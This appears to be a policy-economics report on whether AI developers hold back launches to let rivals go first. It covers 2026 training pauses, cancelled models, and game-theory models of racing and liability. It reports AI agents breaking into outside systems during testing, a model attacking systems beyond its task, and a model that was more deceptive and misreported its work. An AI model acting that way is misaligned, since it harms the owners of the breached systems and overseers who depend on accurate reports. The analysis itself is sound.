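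Google reacted differently with AI Overviews, the written answers at the top of its search results. Soon after their US launch in May 2024, they advised people to put glue on pizza and eat rocks. Google restricted some kinds of answer but kept the feature. Liz Reid, its head of search, told employees that the company would not hold back AI features over occasional problems (Search Engine Land's *Head of Google Search*). Less than two years earlier, Google had cited the risk of such errors as a reason for not releasing LaMDA. The feature's 1.5 billion users may not trust its answers, since anyone who uses Google's search engine is likely to see them.

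In December 2024, Apple's phones displayed a summary of news alerts, under the BBC's name, with the false claim that a murder suspect had shot himself. Apple suspended news summaries in January 2025 and brought them back that September with a warning, letting users choose whether to turn them on. In March 2025, it also postponed until 2026 a more capable version of its assistant, Siri, which it had shown in June 2024.

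Apple seems to have delayed the new Siri because it was unfinished, not because it chose to wait, since it had already advertised the product. Customers sued over features they had not received, so Apple was penalized for promising early without having launched anything. But it could withstand the delay. Its iPhone revenue reached a record of about $85 billion in the last quarter of 2025, and in January 2026 it announced that Google's models would help run the new Siri. Like Uber with driverless cars, Apple kept its customers while another company developed the technology.

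The most serious of these failures involved Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. In late December 2025 and early January 2026, people used it to create sexualised images of real women and children from their photographs. xAI first limited image editing to paying subscribers and then blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothes. In January, Malaysia blocked Grok for about 12 days and Indonesia blocked it for about three weeks. Regulators in Britain and the EU opened investigations. The victims bore most of the harm, which a company's user numbers do not measure.

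Going first had little to do with any of these later penalties. Other companies had released image generators before Gemini and Grok, and Bing was giving AI-written answers more than a year before AI Overviews. The later firms still had public failures, mostly because they made mistakes of their own.

The user figures are weak evidence because chatbot use was growing everywhere. Gemini might have gained even more users without its failure, and Google can promote it through its phones and search engine. The available figures rule out only a collapse in use, and there is no good estimate of how many people left any of these products because of a scandal.

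Google's late start did not do lasting damage to its value either. By November 2025, Alphabet's market value was close to $4 trillion, while shares in SoftBank, one of OpenAI's largest investors, fell on worries about competition from Gemini (Fortune (2025)). The next month, OpenAI declared a "code red" of its own (Fortune (2025)). ChatGPT still had the larger audience, with about 800 million weekly users in October 2025. Google could recover from launching second because it had income from search, its own AI chips and billions of existing users. A startup that waited as long would probably have run out of money.

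## Have developers of the most capable AI models waited for one another?

Companies have held back several frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, since 2019. There is little sign that any company was waiting for a rival to launch first. Companies seem to have become more careful after a rival's failure in 2026, though it happened in testing and not in a product on sale.

### GPT-2 and its imitators

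In February 2019 OpenAI described GPT-2, a model that could continue almost any piece of text, but released only the smallest of its four versions. It feared that people would use the largest, with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse. It released the other three in increasing order of size, in May, August and November.

Meanwhile, other developers were building similar models. The AI company Hugging Face and a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington followed OpenAI's example and released models in stages. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced in June that he had copied the full model and would publish it. After talking to OpenAI and others, he decided not to, because he did not want to undermine an early attempt to establish a custom of caution.

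In August OpenAI reported that it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and that nobody had yet released a model as large as the full version. Within days, two recent graduates of Brown University released one that had cost them about $50,000 in computing. Salesforce released a slightly larger model in September.

OpenAI therefore released its full model only after others had released similar ones, as a firm waiting for a rival would. But it had announced its staged release by May, before any of them, and it was not selling GPT-2, so it lost little income by waiting. Leahy and the others who held back did so because OpenAI had, not because they hoped it would take the first risk. In the model by Choi and colleagues, each firm may want to launch only if its rival does, so both can end up waiting. With GPT-2, the others' restraint lasted only until one small team disagreed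 with it.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software. The company gave access only to selected organisations, many of which maintain widely used software, so that they could fix flaws before attackers found them. This was still a launch, since people outside Anthropic could use the model, but restricting access limited both the danger and the income.

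OpenAI took a similar approach at first. About a week later, it offered vetted security workers a version of GPT-5.4 adapted for cybersecurity. But later in April it released GPT-5.5 to paying customers generally, relying on safeguards to block dangerous requests. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found that GPT-5.5 performed about as well as Mythos Preview in its cybersecurity tests. OpenAI predicted in its cybersecurity plan that such abilities would probably not stay with a few American developers for long. A company that believes this will expect that holding back a model gives defenders some extra time, but not much.

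Anthropic released a safer version of Mythos in June, within about two months of GPT-5.5's release. Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, said it was being "deliberately more conservative", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*. Anthropic's decision to change the product first suggests that its own worries about misuse mattered more than who had launched before it, though the timing would also fit a company waiting for a rival to take the first risk.

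### OpenAI's pauses in August and September

In the summer of 2026, AI agents being tested at several companies got into outside computer systems without permission, most notoriously when OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face in July. OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it planned to launch next. In this type of training, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results.

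OpenAI disclosed the pause on 18 August, while its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold. That run restarted on 28 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes "great cost and delays to frontier research". The company's new monitoring systems, for example, needed about 20% as much computing power as the work they monitored.

OpenAI slowed its next model, Astra, for a separate reason. Its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, sets a "Critical" level for models that can attack well-protected computer systems with little or no human help. On 7 August the company said it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. It paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). This may have been the first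 time a frontier developer publicly slowed a model over cybersecurity (Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026)).

By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level and that the model's safeguards were good enough for a launch. In one test of whether a model would attack systems outside its task, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol tried 56% of the time with its safeguards off, while Astra never did (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026). OpenAI launched the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, at first limiting its most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers.

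On 25 September, OpenAI again stopped training its latest models. It said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and that it expected to pause again in future (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). The Chinese newspaper 北京商报 reported that OpenAI also abandoned one training run and planned to start a new one (*OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练*, 2026).

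Three days later, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. OpenAI confirmed the report. In tests, the new model had been more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra and had sometimes misreported its work (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the new model was less lazy than its predecessor but didn't stay within the limits of its task well enough.

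OpenAI could cancel this model more easily than the one before it. Gangwar (2026) noted in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* that customers already had GPT-6 Astra and that OpenAI had released two other models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, the week before.

### Anthropic's delays

Anthropic had also paused some advanced training by early September. In *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, Nolan (2026) described the company as the second of the leading developers to disclose such a pause. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work, according to 北京商报.

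On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced a longer delay, which moved the pretraining of the company's next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first main stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text. Amodei said Anthropic would use the extra time of at least six weeks to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended, and to protect it from theft. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the announcement, in which he said that no incident had prompted the decision.

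According to some headlines, Anthropic had delayed a release. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, described a six-week delay to a public launch, although Amodei had given that figure only for training. Nolan (2026) correctly reported a training delay, but under the headline *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*.

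The confusion is understandable, because Amodei also disclosed that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models after finding that its classifiers, the filters that detect misuse, were not yet good enough. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported this pause. Anthropic had also limited its employees' use of one frontier model while it improved its monitoring. Amodei did not link the six weeks to either measure.

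### Pauses and launches side by side

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| July and August | Pauses some training for two weeks, then slows Astra | | |
| 2–3 September | Launches GPT-6 Astra | News emerges of a temporary pause in some training | |
| Late September | Launches GPT-6 Sol and Luna, pauses training again and cancels GPT-6.1 Astra | | |
| By late October | | Claude Opus 5.5 is available | Gemini 4 is available |
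| 9 November | | Launches Claude Fable 5.2 | |
| By 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra is available | | |
| 30 November | | Announces that it has delayed pretraining until January | |

The companies kept launching models throughout these months. OpenAI was selling GPT-6.2 Astra about seven weeks after the news that it had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. None of the companies is known to have held back a finished model because its rivals had not released one.

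The launch of GPT-6 Astra is the best evidence that developers have not waited for one another. Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at the Critical level, and the company had told the White House that it planned to delay the launch. If OpenAI had mainly feared being blamed for going first, it could have waited to see what happened when a rival released a similar model. Instead, it launched Astra less than four weeks after its first public warning. It reduced the risk by restricting who could use the most dangerous functions, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, so it had less reason to wait for a rival.

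It is harder to tell whether anyone launched because a rival had. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were both new in November, which fits a race, but these companies release models so often that some launches will fall close together by chance. And since a company can't build a frontier model in a few days, it can at most respond to a rival's announcement by bringing forward the launch of a model that is nearly ready.

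Anthropic's training delay does not fit well with a strategy of waiting for a rival to go first. A firm that wants to go second should train its model, test it and keep it ready, so that it can follow as soon as a rival's launch goes well. Delaying pretraining made Anthropic slower to follow. The delay would make sense as waiting only if training itself were dangerous and Anthropic hoped to learn from a rival's training run, which Amodei did not give as a reason.

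### Learning from OpenAI's failure

Companies did pay attention to what had gone wrong at OpenAI. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that every frontier developer should act as if the Hugging Face breach had happened to it. In the terms of the earlier models, Amodei was saying that risks are highly correlated between companies. If so, a rival's failure alone could justify a pause.

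But Anthropic also had its own evidence. 北京商报 reported that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs in July and August and found three incidents involving its models. Amodei said the incidents at other companies, including Anthropic, were similar to OpenAI's but less severe. Once a company has found a fault in its own systems, it learns much less from a rival's failure. OpenAI's breach may still have mattered by giving Anthropic a reason to review its test runs.

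This is an information spillover, but it does not show that Anthropic had been waiting. Anthropic was already training and testing its own models when the news came, just as the drug companies that abandoned trials after a rival's drug failed were already running those trials.

### How investors and customers reacted

Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened on 30 November, according to Nolan. This rise is very weak evidence that investors reward caution, which would give companies less reason to race.

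The shares had begun trading on 19 November, so there were only six earlier trading days to show how much they normally moved. If they typically moved by 4% a day, a rise of 7% or more would happen by chance about once in 25 days. Investors also had other news to consider. Over the weekend, rumours had spread that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption, though Anthropic had not confirmed them and some experts doubted them.

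Even if the announcement caused the rise, investors may not have been rewarding caution. They might have concluded that Anthropic was far enough ahead that a delay would do it little harm, or that new regulation would hurt its rivals more. Anthropic had also just raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record (Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*), so a six-week delay was unlikely to leave it short of money. An opening price can also change by the end of the day. A better test would compare share-price reactions to many delays at several companies, adjusting for movements in the wider market.

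There is no good public estimate of how many customers OpenAI lost or kept because of its pauses. Neither pause took away a product. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI kept working on products for customers during the first. During the second, ChatGPT and the service other companies use to build on OpenAI's models ran normally. Customers would therefore have noticed only that the next model came later.

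The cancelled launch is a better test because people who wanted a model more capable than GPT-6 Astra could look elsewhere in October. To measure the effect, a researcher would need to know how much individual customers spent with each company before and after the cancellation. Total sales would not be enough, because even if nobody cared about the pause, they could rise because the whole market was growing or fall because Gemini 4 and Claude Opus 5.5 were good.

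### Four other explanations

The companies say they judged the risk too high. OpenAI's decisions fit this explanation fairly well. It first published its Preparedness Framework in 2023, long before GPT-6.1 Astra existed, and it gave up a planned product after Astra failed its tests. It also restarted its largest training run after putting new security requirements in place. However, OpenAI wrote the standards, ran many of the tests and chose which results to publish. It probably also considered the risk to itself, since another serious incident so soon after the Hugging Face breach could have done it more damage than the first.

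Companies can also slow down together without a formal agreement, because each may feel safer slowing if it can see that the other has. On the day Amodei's September essay appeared, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, publicly agreed on the need to "pace the frontier" and promised to match Anthropic's commitment to let independent evaluators work inside the company (Reece (2026), in *Pacing the frontier*).

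The dates only partly support this explanation. OpenAI's first pause came before the essay, and its second followed new incidents. Anthropic's delay began in November, when both companies had just launched new models, so any understanding between them covered training at most. Amodei also wrote that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support. Anthropic described its delay as its own decision, although in February it had dropped an earlier commitment to pause training, partly because rivals might carry on.

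An industry-wide slowdown would also suit whichever company was ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slowdown. Anthropic therefore had less to lose from one than a company trying to catch up would have, though this doesn't make the call insincere.

The companies may instead have been preparing for regulation. Axios reported that in August the Trump administration was developing a process for evaluating models before their release and had briefed some companies on it. A company that expects such a review has a reason to fix its safeguards early. But fear of a federal crackdown is an unlikely reason for OpenAI's second pause, because at about that time, in September, President Trump said the US would not be "putting on brakes".

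Regulation is a more plausible motive for Anthropic's November announcement. It came within a month of midterm elections that gave Democrats control of the House, and Johnson noted that the party's House leader had promised to make AI regulation a priority. Amodei announced the delay in the same essay in which he outlined new laws. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, also placed the delay among growing calls for restrictions. Anthropic could be trying to influence the law, to show that the rules it wants are workable, or both. But the election result cannot have been the reason for the delay if Anthropic decided on it before the election.

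The least flattering explanation is that Anthropic wanted good publicity. It was under pressure from people worried about AI safety. More than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading, and a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Amodei has openly described reputation as part of the company's strategy. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that responsible practices attract job candidates, which pushes other companies to copy those practices.

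A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the delay was real. Anthropic might have just finished pretraining a set of models and planned to spend the next six weeks on later stages of training anyway, in which case it would be presenting an ordinary gap in its schedule as a sacrifice. Another commenter replied that an employee would probably expose Anthropic if it were using the announcement as cover for racing ahead.

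Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, six weeks would use up almost half its lead. But how far the delay sets Anthropic back depends on what its researchers and computers do in the meantime. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 employees, including several senior leaders, from building models to work on safety and security. The reassignment is better evidence than the announcement that Anthropic gave something up, since those people would otherwise have been improving its products.

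Publicity explains OpenAI's cancelled launch less well, because the news came out through a newspaper. A company that wanted credit for its caution would probably have announced the decision itself. It also probably wouldn't have wanted a story about its new model deceiving people to appear just before its developer conference.

More than one of these explanations may apply to the same decision. Mowshowitz, a critic of Anthropic's strategy, accepts in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that the company sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, but adds that circumstances sometimes compel its decisions in ways outsiders cannot easily see.

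### What evidence would separate them?

A cautious company and one that only wanted to look cautious could publish the same announcement, so internal records would be more useful.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Own assessment of risk | Managers set a standard in advance, the model failed it, and they held back even when a rival launched |
| Waiting for a rival | A finished model sat unused until a rival's launch went well, and managers had discussed letting the rival go first |
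| Informal coordination | Companies discussed their plans beforehand, or one resumed as soon as the other did |
| Anticipating regulation | Lawyers or lobbyists helped choose the dates, and the company resumed when a proposed rule failed |
| Publicity | The announcement changed no schedule, budget or staffing |

Future launches may also help show whether Anthropic delayed because of its own assessment of risk. If a rival releases a much more capable model before January, that explanation will look weaker if Anthropic immediately starts pretraining with its security work unfinished, and stronger if it delays again, as Amodei said it might.

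Some outsiders may soon see part of the internal evidence. According to Johnson, Anthropic has given evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture access similar to an employee's. They could check when Anthropic had originally planned to begin pretraining and what its computers did during the six weeks. To learn why managers chose the delay, they would also need to read what those managers wrote to each other before announcing it.

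## Does holding back a launch slow development?

A company that holds back a launch can keep developing AI. Most of a first-mover penalty, such as lawsuits and bad publicity, comes from what happens when outsiders use a product. The company can avoid these penalties by keeping a model private while training it further, letting its own staff use it and building the next one. Holding back a launch and holding back development are therefore separate choices. OpenAI did both in September 2026, when it cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra and paused training.

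### The gap between internal and public models

Some of the best evidence on what companies keep private comes from METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026, held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data.

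新智元's *Anthropic最强Model 4首次曝光！RSI狂飙2倍速* (2026), a Chinese news article on METR's findings, lists three models that Anthropic finished training between July and October but had not released by early November. The newest, Model 4, scored 178.6 on Anthropic's overall capability index. Two public models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, scored 174.5 and 172.5. Model 4 led Opus 5.5 by 4.1 points, about twice Opus 5.5's 2-point lead over Mythos 5.1.

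On 23 September, METR (2026) recorded its observations of an early version of Model 3. Anthropic released that model as Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, almost seven weeks later. By then it had finished training Model 4, so it still had a newer model it had not released. Anthropic may not have been waiting for a rival during those weeks, since testing a model before launch also takes time.

Anthropic's development sped up while it kept these models private. METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the change is clear only if one counts internal models, because public models alone could still fit a steady trend with one jump.

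METR's estimate of the speedup is uncertain. On Anthropic's index, progress was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. The figures cover only one company, and its rivals may keep more or less private than Anthropic does.

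Unreleased models can also be risky. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that models from mid-July had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research, though METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low. The AI agents that broke into outside computer systems that summer did so during testing. A penalty only on launches gives companies little reason to prevent such incidents.

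### When would two rivals stop developing?

In January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. He replied, "I think so", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask why two firms that would both support a joint pause might still keep going.

In the model, two firms develop a technology at the same steady speed, and each decides when to stop for good. A firm's profit rises as its own technology improves and falls as its rival's does. Development may also cause a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. The hazard, meaning the chance of disaster per unit of time, depends on how advanced the leading firm's technology is. Only further development creates this danger, so once both firms stop, they can safely keep earning from what they have built.

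Suppose another month of development would permanently raise a firm's profit by 3% but carry a 2% chance of disaster. The firm could gain 3% of all its future profit and expects to lose 2% of it, so it continues. It stops when the gain is no larger than the hazard:

(∂π/∂x) / π ≤ λ(x),

where x is the firm's level of technology, π is its profit and λ(x) is the hazard. The left side is the proportional gain from going slightly further while the rival stays where it is.

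If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, neither goes past the point where this condition first holds for two firms that are level. A firm that stops there knows its rival will notice. The rival then has nothing to gain from continuing, even though no one is trying to catch up with it, so it stops as well.

That point may still be dangerously far along. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, if the unit of time is a year, the hazard starts at a rate of 20% a year and keeps growing. A firm whose rival never got started would stop after 1.9 years, but two firms can go on for up to 3.5 years, by which time the hazard has reached 80% a year. Part of what each gains by going further comes at the other's expense, so they go past the point that would maximise their combined profit.

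### Why each firm wants to stop second

A company can see a rival's launch on the day it happens, but may take much longer to find out that a rival has stopped training. Until it finds out, it keeps developing, so the firm that stopped first falls behind and still faces the risk of disaster.

Fudenberg and Koh work through an extreme case in which disaster would come after one year on average if either firm continued development. Development raises a firm's own profit at a rate of 50% a year and lowers its rival's at a rate of 25% a year, and the discount rate is 10%. The table shows the payoffs from their formulas for two detection delays, measured in years of current profit.

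| | Average delay of one year | Average delay of one month |
|---|---|---|
| Both stop at once | 10 | 10 |
| Stopping second | 6.9 | 9.6 |
| Stopping first | 4.7 | 9.1 |
| Both continue until disaster | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Both firms do best if they stop together. But if one has to stop before the other, each would rather be second, so both may continue in the hope that the other gives in. In this war of attrition, they develop the technology beyond the point where they would have stopped with perfect information. They go only slightly too far when detection is fast, because holding out gains them little, but they may never stop if detection is slow enough. In this example, that requires an average detection delay of more than 15 years, but only because the danger is so extreme. If the hazard were 0.6 a year instead of 1, seven years would be enough.

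The same reluctance to move first therefore has opposite effects on launches and on development.

| | Waiting to launch | Waiting to stop development |
|---|---|---|
| What each firm wants its rival to do first | Launch | Stop |
| What the second firm gains | It avoids the first-mover penalty and learns from the leader | It ends up with better technology |
| What happens while both hold out | The public gets no product | The technology becomes more dangerous |

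A company might keep a finished model private until a rival launches one, while continuing to train a stronger model because it does not want to be the first to stop.

### How much trust does stopping require?

A firm may also fear that its rival will never stop, whatever the danger. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, trust is the probability each firm gives to its rival being willing to stop. The effect of trust depends on how quickly news travels. With an average detection delay of four years and the other figures as before, their formulas give three ranges:

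- **Below 7%:** Neither firm stops, because its rival is too unlikely to follow. Disaster is certain.
- **From 7% to 30%:** Both may stop if each expects the other to do so on the same date. But neither would stop first, so they may also race until disaster.
- **Above 30%:** A firm gains by stopping first if it expects its rival to race on otherwise. The more trust there is, the less likely the firms are to race forever.

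These percentages are low because racing is almost worthless when disaster is only a year away on average. With a hazard of 0.6 a year, the boundaries rise to 34% and 63%.

One might expect faster detection always to help. But Fudenberg and Koh found that it can first make stopping harder. If trust is about 8%, the outcome changes twice as detection gets faster:

| Average delay before a rival notices | What firms willing to stop might do |
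|---|---|
| More than 28 months | Stop together or race forever |
| 7 to 28 months | Race forever |
| Less than 7 months | One may stop first and the other follow |

When news travels faster, a firm loses less by continuing until it has proof that its rival has stopped, but if both firms wait, neither stops. When news travels faster still, a firm can expect a willing rival to follow its lead quickly, so stopping first becomes worth the risk. Even with instant detection, two willing firms in the model could still have up to about a 30% chance of racing forever when trust is 8%.

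These results assume that stopping is permanent and ends the danger. If the existing technology stayed dangerous, firms would weigh the gain from continuing against the added risk. A high but constant hazard would then give them no reason to stop, and firms already likely to lose everything would have less reason to be careful.

### Why a long gap before launch can undermine a slowdown

Firms may prefer to slow down together without stopping. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change their pace of development at any time. In the model, safety research steadily raises the level of technology that is safe, but more slowly than the firms can advance at top speed. There is no risk of disaster if both firms stay within that level, but if either goes beyond it, both may lose all future profit.

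In one version of the model, a firm's progress stays hidden until it launches, so it can exceed the safe pace without its rival noticing. If the delay between building and launching is L, and the safe pace is a fraction g of top speed, the firm builds a lead of L(1 − g) before the rival can respond. With a safe pace of half the top speed, a six-month delay gives it a lead worth three months of work at full speed. The rival can speed up once it notices, but it can't catch up if both firms have the same top speed.

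This example applies their formula to invented figures. Developing at full speed raises a firm's own profit at a rate of 50% a year and lowers its rival's at a rate of 25%. The safe pace is half of full speed, and exceeding it brings a hazard of 14% a year. The discount rate is 30%. Payoffs are measured in years of starting profit.

| Delay between building and launching | Hidden lead, in months of full-speed work | Value of breaking the slowdown | Value of keeping to it |
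|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5.26 | 5.71 |
| 3 months | 1.5 | 5.43 | 5.71 |
| 6 months | 3 | 5.59 | 5.71 |
| 12 months | 6 | 5.90 | 5.71 |

When the launch delay is short, both firms keep to the safe pace because of the risk of disaster and the prospect of a race. Once the delay exceeds about eight months, the hidden lead is worth more to a firm than safety, and the firms no longer keep to that pace.

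This limit exists only at intermediate levels of risk. If the hazard were below 12.5% a year in this example, the firms would rather race than slow down together, even with no delay. If it were at least 25%, they could sustain a joint slowdown no matter how long the delay was.

A first-mover penalty on launches could therefore make a joint slowdown harder to sustain. If it leads companies to keep finished models private for longer, each has more time to build a lead its rivals cannot see. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could gain by letting outside evaluators such as METR reveal their internal progress before launch. METR's November report partly did so, since rivals learned that Model 4 existed and how it had scored. But when trust is low, as in the earlier model, somewhat faster detection might only encourage companies to wait for proof that others have slowed down.

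The model also treats hidden technology as harmless and unprofitable until a firm launches it. The break-ins of summer 2026 are a reason to doubt that it is harmless. And if an unreleased AI model speeds up research, as METR believes Anthropic's models do, a company could build a hidden lead faster than the formula implies.

### Does a delayed launch cut off money and data?

A first-mover penalty could also slow development indirectly by delaying launches. A company that delays a launch gives up sales that would help pay for development, learns less from users and may find it harder to raise money. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* leaves out this effect because it assumes that firms develop technology at no cost.

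How much the lost sales matter depends on how long the delay lasts and what else the company sells. Suppose a company spends 100 a year on development, with 60 coming from sales and 40 from investors, and a new model would raise its sales by 20%. Delaying the launch by three months costs it 3, or 3% of its yearly budget. If it had no other product, it would have no sales until the launch and would depend entirely on investors. It might save some money in the meantime by running experiments on the computers that would have served customers.

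The history of chatbots gives some support to the argument about data, since Google learned less about what users wanted by keeping LaMDA mostly private. Sergey Brin said Google also invested too little in the technology, but a lack of sales cannot explain that, because Google had plenty of income from search. Its leaders may have held back both the product and the investment because they doubted that chatbots were worth the risk.

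A delayed launch may slow a company's rivals more than the company itself. Google's chatbot team worked much faster after ChatGPT launched, and would probably have kept its earlier pace for longer if OpenAI had waited. Anthropic kept its first version of Claude private to avoid speeding up its rivals in a similar way.

METR's findings suggest that holding back one model now slows its developer less than it used to. If AI accounts for most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, much of the benefit of a new model comes from using it internally, which does not require a launch. But Anthropic was selling other models throughout the period METR studied, so its experience does not show how fast a company could develop AI with nothing on the market.

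## Could rules make firms more willing to wait?

Rules can make firms more willing to wait, but a penalty strong enough to do so may mean that only a reckless firm launches first, or that no firm launches at all. Some rules lower the leader's payoff (V1), some raise the follower's (V2), and others make it more rewarding for both firms to hold back and test.

| Tool | Payoff it changes | Legal status in early December 2026 |
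|---|---|---|
| Liability | Lowers V1, and V2 by less if the follower can learn | New EU rules apply from 9 December; US rules come mostly from the states |
| Open weights and easier switching | Lower V1 and raise V2 | The EU has switching rules for cloud services; no law requires firms to publish weights |
| Better tests | Raise the payoff when both firms wait | The EU requires tests of the most capable models; outside testing in the US is mostly voluntary |
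| Incident disclosure | Raises V2 if rivals see the reports | The EU and California require some reports to government |
| Compulsory delay | Removes the option of moving early | Proposed in the US |
| Company clauses about rivals | Raise V2 | Voluntary policies |

### How much should an unsafe launch cost?

In the earlier model of two AI firms, L is what an unsafe product costs the firm that launches it, compared with a profit of 1 from a safe one. Choi and colleagues also work out how large L should be. Suppose a safe product gives consumers a benefit of C on top of the firm's profit, and an unsafe one does total harm of D. If the chance that it is unsafe is λ, a firm with no rivals gains from one period of sales when (1 − λ) > λL. Society gains when (1 − λ)(1 + C) > λD. The two conditions match when

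L = D/(1 + C).

If D is 6 and C is 4, for example, L should be 1.2. The firm pays a fifth of the harm because it receives a fifth of the benefit. Making it pay for all the harm would prevent some launches that consumers would have gained from. The formula addresses only deterrence, not who should compensate the victims for the rest of the harm.

The earlier example in which the leader keeps 80% of the market (k = 0.8) shows how a higher L affects competing firms. The two products again carry identical risks, with a 60% chance of being unsafe, and β is the share of unsafe products that tests detect.

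| First period | L = 1, β = 0.75 | L = 1.2, β = 0.75 | L = 1, β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launching alone (V1) | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Following a rival's launch (V2) | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Both launching | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Both waiting | 0.069 | 0.043 | 0.143 |
| Outcome | Both launch | Both wait | Both launch or both wait |

Raising L from 1 to 1.2 is enough to make both firms wait. It lowers a lone leader's payoff by 0.12 but doesn't change a follower's, because the follower launches only after the leader's product has proved safe. A penalty on every launch did little to make firms wait for one another in the simple waiting game, but the follower in that game learned nothing from the leader. Even if the two products' risks were unrelated, the higher L would lower the follower's payoff by only 0.02 in this example, because the follower has had time to test.

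However, the formula does not correct for competition. With L set to D/(1 + C), both firms wait once L exceeds about 1.11, although society would gain from a launch until L reached about 1.19. Between those values, each firm would like to learn from the other's launch, so neither launches. With better tests, firms may instead race when society would do better if both waited, as when β is 0.9 and L is 1.

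### Liability law in late 2026

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if they were not careless, and it explicitly covers software, including AI. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume that a product was defective if technical complexity makes the defect excessively difficult for the victim to prove.

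The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of personal data. Only individuals can claim compensation, so a company would have to rely on other law if an AI agent broke into its computers, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. In 2025, the European Commission withdrew its proposal for a separate directive on AI liability.

One of the directive's defences favours the firm that goes first. A manufacturer can escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time. The first firm to cause a new kind of harm has the best chance of proving this, though member states may restrict the defence. Suppose a failure costs 100 and the defence works half the time for the leader and never for a follower. The leader then expects to pay 50 and the follower 100. The advantage is smaller for a chatbot that runs on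 the company's own computers, because the company is also liable for defects that become discoverable while the product is under its control.

In the US, people harmed by AI mostly have to sue under state law. The AI LEAD Act, introduced in the Senate in 2025 by Senators Durbin and Hawley, would let people sue AI developers under federal product liability law. Senator Lummis's RISE Act, introduced the same year, would instead protect developers from some lawsuits over professionals' use of their products if the developers published enough about how their models work. Either bill will lapse if Congress has not passed it by early January 2027.

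The larger dispute is over whether federal law should replace state law. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026), a response to Senator Cantwell's framework for frontier AI, argues for a single federal statute that overrides state laws because a patchwork of rules is costly and confusing. According to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. If a federal law blocked state lawsuits without creating a federal right to sue, L would fall and firms would have less reason to wait.

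### Punitive damages for near misses

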